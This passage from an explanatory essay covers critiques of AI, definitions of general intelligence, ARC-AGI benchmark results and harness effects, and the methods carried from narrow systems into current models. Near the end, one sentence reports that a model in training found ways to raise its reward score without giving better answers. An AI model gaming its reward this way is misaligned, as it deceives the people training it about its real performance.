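| Human words for machine abilities can mislead | McDermott, Mitchell | Survives |
| Intelligence depends on having a body | Dreyfus, Mitchell | Weakened but not settled |

The claim about recognition was proved wrong early. Learned features worked for digits at Bell Labs in 1989 and later for photographs. *What Computers Can't Do* also quotes a 1968 conference paper reporting that joined-up handwriting "defies all attempts", but thirty years later machines were reading it to sort mail.

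Dreyfus's defenders can fairly say that his main target was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguish this school from the one that used statistics and modelled its machines on the brain. Today's models descend from the brain-inspired school, and their success without hand-written rules supports Hubert Dreyfus's view that common sense is not a list of facts. But his 1965 claim was about digital computers in general, and neural networks run on digital computers. In 2012, the year a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, he was still saying that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI.

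*AI prediction case study 2*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, reaches a similar verdict on the 1965 paper. It credits Dreyfus with correctly predicting, often for the right reasons, that the optimism of the time would fade, but faults him for treating real difficulties as permanent limits without allowing for new methods. A commenter on the article compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, since someone who always predicts failure will be right whenever progress is slow. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given correct explanations.

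Mitchell's claims were more cautious and have held up better, although her examples are now dated. She expected AI's cycle of excitement and disappointment to continue, but there has been no new collapse so far. She also quoted a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which looks much less rash now than it did in 2021.

Mitchell's warning about unfamiliar situations still applies. Language models have made illegal moves on random chessboards, KataGo has lost to new versions of the ring attack, and models have failed to improve at a card game with practice. These failures show that current systems still lack some, though not necessarily all, of the flexibility that Dreyfus and Mitchell associated with common sense.

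### What critics say about current models

Critics now make similar arguments about language models. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tested language models on the 1977 text adventure game Zork, repeats Mitchell's warning that words such as "understands" and "thinks" lead people to overestimate the models. It also cites an argument that a system trained only on language can't learn what words mean without a connection to the real world. Better performance won't settle that argument, because its supporters can accept that a model gives the right answers and still deny that it understands them.

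The same paper cites a claim that language models can't produce workable plans or criticise their own work. This claim is about ability, so models' performance can refute it, and it is no longer true of the best models. They can plan long programming tasks, test the results and correct many but not all of their mistakes.

Yann LeCun, of the Bell Labs group, is one of the best-known critics. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) lists him among those who consider language models a dead end and quotes his view that "AI systems today are all forms of System 1". System 1 is a psychologist's term for fast, automatic thinking. LeCun proposes systems built around world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what their actions will do.

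LeCun accepts that language models are useful but thinks that general intelligence needs a different design, which is close to Dreyfus's point about climbing a tree to reach the moon. Supporters of scaling reply that existing designs may be enough, given more data, more computing power and better training. Continued improvement is slight evidence for their view, but it can't settle the dispute, because a design that will never reach general intelligence could also keep improving until it hits its limit.

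*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* takes a position between the two. It argues that the patterns language models learn are a necessary part of general intelligence, but that the models lack a layer to select and coordinate those patterns. If that is right, language models are a first step, but making them larger will not be enough.

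## Measuring breadth instead of skill

A high score on a single task won't settle the dispute over language models, because a narrow system can get one too. Researchers have therefore tried to measure breadth. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a score for success across every possible environment, François Chollet designed tests of how efficiently a system learns something new, and other groups grade systems against a list of human abilities. Someone always has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such decision is arbitrary.

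### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter, a computer scientist, summed up earlier definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which gives the agent observations and rewards.
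- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- **Υ** is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist earns the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns half the reward in each of the three.

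| Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | **0.03** | **0.20** |

The generalist wins easily. With realistic numbers the specialist would do even worse, because a program that simulates chess surely needs several hundred bits. At 300 bits, perfect chess would add about 10⁻⁹⁰ to the score. The formula therefore gives Deep Blue almost no credit for chess, but it also gives almost none for anything else people find interesting.

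Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no procedure can find K for all of them. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score in 2011 by using randomly generated programs as environments, and tested simple learning agents on them.

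K also depends on the programming language, so someone has to choose one. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice can completely change how agents rank. Choosing a language therefore favours some tasks over others, though less visibly than picking the tasks directly.

### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on how well it performs, regardless of what it knew at the start. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought a measure of intelligence had to account for that initial knowledge. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, the less built-in knowledge and practice a system needs to handle an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent it is.

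On this view, a developer can produce skill without intelligence. In the extreme case, a program that stored the right move for every position in a game would play perfectly, but it would have learned nothing it could use if a rule changed. Deep Blue got much of its skill from chess knowledge that its designers built in, while AlphaGo Zero got its skill from 4.9 million practice games. Someone who played five games of Go a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, roughly a ninetieth as many. AlphaGo Zero would be the stronger player, but by Chollet's definition the person would probably be better at learning Go.

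An adult trying a new game also brings years of experience with objects, space and other people's intentions. To account for this, Chollet proposed testing people and machines on tasks that need only "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, shapes, numbers and goals that young children have. His formula for intelligence, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on a kind of complexity that can't be computed, so he also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC.

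### An ARC puzzle and the three versions

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first grid of each example contains several green outlines on a black background. In the second grid, every closed outline is filled with yellow, but any outline with a gap is still black inside. The test grid contains outlines of new shapes and sizes, one of which is missing a single cell in a corner. The solver must draw the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Most people would see the rule quickly. Memorising it would not help with the next puzzle, where coloured blocks might fall until they hit something.

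Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The table draws mainly on the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles | Turn-based games |
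| Main difficulty | Finding one rule from a few examples | Combining several rules or steps | Finding out the rules and the goal by playing |
| Usual time for a person | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | A few minutes, up to about 20 |

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that. The player has to discover what the keys do, which shapes are dangerous and what completes a level. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

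The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with the number needed by people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Trying everything therefore lowers the score, even if it eventually works. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

That baseline is higher than it sounds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Results on the original puzzles were similar. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed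 (updated)*, crowd workers solved an average of 64% of one public set, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten people who tried them.

### How scores rose

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a network further on each new puzzle's examples. Larger language models on their own did poorly, and the big improvement came from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

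On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3% in May 2025. The table shows later results, with figures from ARC Prize, including its *Results* page, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Best frontier model | March 2026 | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
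| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI found that the official harness used in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

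ARC Prize replied that using one setup for every model keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes scores for both the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and an adapted one, which uses the memory features that the model's developer built.

Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Across the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tried, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The adapted score is the better measure of what the model can learn, because that setup uses the memory features that OpenAI's customers use for other work. The standard score is better for comparing different developers' models under equal conditions. The choice of setup can change the ranking, as Claude Fable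 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but trails it on the adapted one.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It tracked objects and rules in its own compact shorthand. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built a maze solver for the game with guards, then added programs for combat and predicting the patrols.

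It was much less efficient with money. The cheapest adapted run cost $17,332. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a full benchmark of more than 150 games. Even if the run had covered 150 of them, it would have cost about $116 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Can a test of generality become a narrow target?

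Developers can practise for a test of learning just as they can for a test of skill. ARC Prize's staff believe this happened to the first two versions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how it could work:

1. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like ARC's.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
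4. The process repeats, perhaps for millions of puzzles, until almost any hidden puzzle resembles one the model has seen.

The developer then has a model whose skill comes from practice, which is what Chollet warned about. As evidence, the paper cites Gemini 3's written reasoning on one puzzle, which used ARC's number code for colours although the instructions had not mentioned it. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice.

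Small specialised systems provide stronger evidence that a good ARC score doesn't require general intelligence. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The network is smaller than DeepFace, but its score is more than ten times o3's in 2025. Nobody would expect it to translate a letter or write a program, both of which o3 could do.

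People can also tailor the software around a general-purpose model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software, up from 13.3% with the official setup. The model's weights were the same, so the improvement came from the researchers' method. Writing down a theory and testing it is useful far beyond ARC, but by Chollet's definition it still counts as knowledge the designers supplied.

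The 2026 competition shows how much engineering can go into one test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source language model that ran without internet access. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each grid puzzle, and another revised their answers. For the games, the agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

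In response to the problem, ARC's makers try to make the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games helps less. They also keep replacing the test. They describe the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, so it has to change as the gap does. Faisal reports that they plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

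The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC Prize's test. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence, because the test's games are small and have fixed rules and definite endings. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof, so its response does not seem to be an example of the AI effect. Its staff had also expected people to keep learning the games in fewer actions than AI, but people held that advantage for less than six months.

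The ARC-AGI-3 scores are much better evidence of breadth than a win at chess, because the models had to work out new rules without retraining. But the score counts only the actions a model takes in the game, not the earlier practice that Chollet's definition also includes. A model that has trained on thousands of similar games can therefore look like a faster learner than it is.

### Two ways to grade breadth

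Other researchers grade systems against a range of human abilities. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates how well a system performs and separately classifies it as narrow or general. The table gives some of its 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
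| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

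"Levels of AGI" rates skill and breadth separately. Deep Blue ranks three levels above the 2023 version of ChatGPT for performance, but only ChatGPT counts as general. To reach a given level as a general system, an AI must perform that well on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The paper leaves the list of tasks for later work, so two people could put the same 2026 model on different levels, depending on how much weight they give to proving theorems, playing chess or remembering last week's conversation.

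*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defines general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and several kinds of memory. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 did very well at reading, writing and mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

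The score of 57 is now more than a year old. Models have become far better at on-the-spot reasoning, as the ARC results show. Long-term memory seems to have improved less, since three leading 2026 models did not get better at a card game with practice.

Hendrycks and colleagues' list is much more specific than the levels, but the total depends on how they combine the ten scores. Adding them lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia. If they multiplied the scores instead, one zero would reduce the total to zero, and GPT-5 would score no higher than a pocket calculator. Both methods are mathematically valid, but they reflect different opinions about how much a missing ability matters.

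### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. To rank all systems on one scale, someone would have to divide intelligence into kinds of task, decide how important each kind is, measure performance on all of them, and choose a way to combine the results. Every step offers several reasonable options. Model X might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible Model Y with a very different answer.

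Measuring breadth requires first deciding which abilities count as general intelligence, and vision shows how hard that is. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, so it seems odd to leave vision out, but it also seems odd to treat it as the same ability as solving word puzzles. Choosing tasks that people care about makes the decision easier but favours people. Humans can't dodge a ball while hovering in place or sense electrical fields in water, and it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge them by how well they cope in the sea.

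IQ tests don't solve the problem either. Language models can score above the human average on them, but almost nobody takes that alone as proof of human-level intelligence. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who are good at puzzles tend to be good at other things too. The same may not be true of a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is not what people expect. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A person would never do that, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. On this view, a single absurd mistake or brilliant result is weak evidence about a system's general ability. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, for instance, doesn't show that it is bad at the rest of Go.

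### Do AI systems' scores go together?

The main reply is that scores on different tasks are not independent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, now called *g*, that contributes to performance in every subject. If AI systems show the same pattern, the choice of weights matters less.

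Suppose model A scores 80 on one test and 70 on another, while model B scores 60 and 50. A is ahead under any weighting of the tests. If A instead scores 80 and 50, and B scores 60 and 70, A is ahead only if the first test gets more than half the weight. Strong correlations between tests make the first situation more common, so different scales will usually rank two systems in the same order, even if the size of the gap differs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

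Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one underlying dimension accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in standard test scores among about a hundred publicly available models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found a less unified pattern in 29 models. Three factors, corresponding roughly to reasoning, comprehension and predicting words, explained the scores on 27 tasks better than one did.

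ARC's own figures also fit the pattern. ARC Prize lists 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The tests share makers and some aims, so this is only modest evidence about unrelated abilities. Even between these related tests, there are large exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on one test and 7.8% on the other, partly because of the setup.

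Epoch AI already combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is useful for following progress over time. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, longer than any model since.

These correlations don't show that machines in general share something like *g*, because language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text. A developer who uses more data and computing power also usually improves many abilities at once. The pattern would weaken if the comparison included narrow systems such as AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any language model but can't read text, or a digit reader, which can't play Go. Correlations among language models can't show whether AlphaZero or the digit reader is more intelligent.

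A single scale can also mislead about language models. o3 plays chess far better than GPT-5.5, even though it scores lower on Epoch AI's index (147.1 versus 158.6, with uncertainty ranges that don't overlap).

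## What carried over from narrow systems to general ones

Three methods from the narrow systems reappear in today's general-purpose models: convolution, learned embeddings, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that succeed. Developers usually reused the designs without the trained weights. Current models are broad mainly because of a fourth method, predicting text on a huge scale, which drew little from work on digit readers, face recognisers or game programs.

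### From digit readers to image encoders

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as the digit-reading version of LeNet-5. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Apart from its size, it differed from the older networks mainly in using dropout and a simpler function inside each unit. Karpathy later added both to the 1989 digit reader.

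In 2015 researchers at Microsoft introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a convolutional network in which groups of layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. This let them train networks with more than a hundred layers. AlphaGo Zero used the same design, so a method first developed for handwriting was applied to photographs and then to Go.

It also reached multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text. These models need an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an influential OpenAI system. OpenAI trained eight versions, five with ResNets as image encoders and three with Vision Transformers.

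A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It applies the same weights to every patch, which keeps some of convolution's weight sharing, but it has fewer built-in assumptions about pictures. Karpathy's miniature transformer, trained on only a few thousand digits, had done worse than a convolutional network. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, and with that much data a network can learn most of what convolution builds in. Most large multimodal models now use transformers for images too.

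### From matching faces to matching captions

FaceNet learned to place pictures of the same person close together, and CLIP learned to do the same with a picture and its caption. CLIP uses one network to embed the picture and another to embed the text, then scores how similar the two embeddings are.

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 3 with its own caption, 1 with "a red bus" and 0 with "a bowl of soup". The program raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. The correct caption has 84% of the total, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that share, or 0.17. The cheque reader's loss had the same form. CLIP's training also compares each caption with all the photographs. A real batch contained 32,768 matching pairs, which made more than a billion wrong pairings possible.

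Radford and colleagues trace this loss to a 2016 paper on metric learning, the field to which FaceNet's triplet loss belongs. The triplet loss compares an anchor with one negative at a time, while the newer loss uses many. The team had first trained a network to predict each caption's exact words, but it learned slowly. Predicting only which words appeared was three times as efficient, and matching whole captions was four times as efficient again.

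A user sorts pictures into categories with CLIP by writing a description of each category, and CLIP picks the description that best matches each picture. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 learned from. FaceNet could add a new person without retraining, and CLIP could do the same for almost anything that people describe in captions.

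OpenAI trained both of CLIP's networks from scratch, so none of their weights came from a face recogniser. Later models, such as LLaVA in 2023, reused CLIP's trained image encoder by connecting it to a language model.

### How little AlphaFold shares with AlphaGo

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, often presents it as AlphaGo's successor. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, Hassabis said that DeepMind started the project as soon as the team got back from Seoul. He called protein folding "a really analogous problem" because both tasks have far too many possibilities to check one by one, and a network can learn which ones are plausible.

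AlphaFold and AlphaGo may have tackled analogous problems, but their methods were very different. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the 2018 version of AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict the distances between amino acids. A second program then adjusted the protein's shape in small steps to fit those predictions. This method had more in common with the image networks than with AlphaGo's search.

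*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the next version of AlphaFold, which was much more accurate and had an entirely new design.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Games against itself | Structures measured in laboratories |
| Feedback | Who won | Distance between predicted and measured atoms |
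| Tree search | Yes | No |
| Specialist knowledge in the design | The rules of Go | Protein geometry and evolution |

AlphaFold 2's network compares a protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. It also processes amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between them must be able to form a triangle.

One training step slightly resembles self-play. The team used the trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 proteins, then trained a new network on a mixture of measured structures and the most confident predictions. Unlike self-play in Go, where the rules determine the winner, this step relied on the old network's own confidence to select which predictions to keep.

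In a 2020 test on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best system's median error was 2.8 ångströms. This was a major success for neural networks but weak evidence that AlphaGo's method transfers. Hassabis told Semafor that AlphaFold "needs its own bespoke architecture".

### AlphaProof and proof as a game

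Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and here the technical details support him. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats a proof as a game. The game is played in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A position consists of what has been proved so far and what remains to be proved. A move is a short command that advances the proof.

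As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates the value of each position, and a tree search uses both. Each move subtracts one point, so a position's value is minus the predicted number of steps needed to finish the proof.

Some moves split a proof into parts. For example, proving that a whole number is even exactly when its square is even requires proving both directions. If one direction needs four more steps and the other needs seven, AlphaProof values the position at −7, based on the longer direction. Similarly, the draughts proof had to deal with every reply by White.

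Mathematics also required two large additions. A network with random weights would almost never find a proof by chance, so the team first trained AlphaProof to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text. They then trained it on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

The other addition was a supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting position like the empty board in Go. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million statements in Lean. Many of the translations could be inaccurate without doing much harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving them.

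At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, according to Google DeepMind (2024), one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed days of computation, while the students had nine hours. AlphaZero's method had transferred to mathematics, but only with the help of a language model's training.

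### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

Reasoning models also learn from the results of their own attempts. Most leading companies say little about how they train them, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, an existing language model writes 16 solutions. A simple program compares the final answers with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases. Training then makes the better solutions more likely, according to this formula:

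advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over the training run, the model's average score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps without being given examples of this.

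This process has no opponent and no tree search. DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, but gave it up early. A chess player chooses among about 35 moves, while a language model chooses each token from more than 100,000. The search also needed a network to judge half-finished solutions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that this network was hard to train, so the model could not keep improving through search as AlphaGo Zero had.

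One failed attempt doesn't rule out using tree search to train reasoning models. *DeepSearch* (2025) put it back into training and concluded that exploring more systematically can often help more than training for longer.

The clearest technical link between games and reasoning models comes from Dota 2, not Go. DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models is a simplified form of PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017 and used to train OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system.

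### Breadth from predicting text

DeepSeek's model could learn from rewards only because it could already solve some problems. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the training can't favor any of them. With a 15.6% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 16 will be right about 93% of the time. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so it would learn almost nothing. AlphaZero could start from random weights because one side sometimes wins a game even when both play badly.

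Rewards for correct answers also did little to broaden the model's abilities. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, was weak at writing and general questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the general-use version, DeepSeek added examples of good conversation and writing, and rewards for being helpful and safe.

Predicting text gives a model much more to learn from than a reward for a right or wrong answer, which carries at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each contest problem. Ordinary text of that length would give a model 12,000 predictions to check, on anything from plumbing to French grammar.

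Text prediction has its own history. In 1951, Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter of an English text. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the cheque reader, helped build an early neural network for predicting words in 2003. The transformer came from research on translation at Google in 2017, and OpenAI then trained larger and larger transformers to predict text. Like the digit readers, these models use backpropagation, and they use embeddings for words, but their designers did not need a face recogniser or a Go program to build them.

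### Gato's 604 tasks

If narrow tasks were direct steps toward general intelligence, training one network on enough of them should help it learn new ones. DeepMind tried this with Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato is a single transformer trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It turned words, pictures, button presses and arm movements into tokens and learned to predict the next word or action. For most tasks, it learned by imitating specialist programs.

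Gato, a single network trained on many tasks, reached at least half the specialists' score on more than 450 of them. This showed that one set of weights could handle many tasks, but not that learning one task improved performance on others. Gato beat the average person in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44.

To test for transfer, the team left four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a few examples of each. They compared it with networks that had trained on less varied data or none.

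| New task | Best preparation | Effect of training only on pictures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | All the other tasks | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the other tasks | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Other tasks in the same 3D world; adding more made no difference | Helpful |
| The Atari game *Boxing* | No earlier training | No benefit |

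Varied training clearly helped with two of the four tasks. It helped no more than closely related practice with the third, and it didn't help with the fourth, *Boxing*. Reed and colleagues suggest that *Boxing* looked too different from the other data.

Gato's earlier training helped most when the new task was very similar to one it had already learned. Gato had learned to stack a red block on a blue one, and the team then gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network without the earlier training succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato also received some simulated demonstrations, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

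Gato is not a decisive test, because it had only 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time, and larger versions adapted better than smaller ones. At that size, training on hundreds of narrow tasks produced transfer mostly between similar tasks. DeepMind's next system of this kind, described in *RoboCat* (2023), used much the same training procedure but only on robot-arm tasks, which had more in common.

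### Why mathematics and code came first

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis lists three things that DeepMind looks for in a problem: an enormous number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator to produce more, and a clear objective. The slides for his Nobel lecture (Hassabis, 2024) give the same list. Go meets all three conditions, and so does proving theorems in Lean, a program that can check conclusively whether a finished proof is correct.

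Two essays from 2025 focus on the last condition. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei writes that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, whereas anyone can invent a new diet in a minute but testing it takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, people agree on what counts as a good answer, and a program can check many answers at once, within seconds and with few mistakes, and rank them by quality.

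Karpathy's *Verifiability* describes the same idea in terms of practice. An AI system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic score. Karpathy thinks this explains why models improve quickly at mathematics and code but more slowly at work that depends on strategy, context or common sense.

For mathematics and code, DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score solutions, because the model being trained tended to find ways to raise the score without giving better answers. For general conversation it had no alternative, so it limited rewards from neural networks to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

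Wei's own evidence is weaker. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few for comparison. Conversation is a partial exception to the law because it is difficult to score automatically, yet models became fluent by imitating text.

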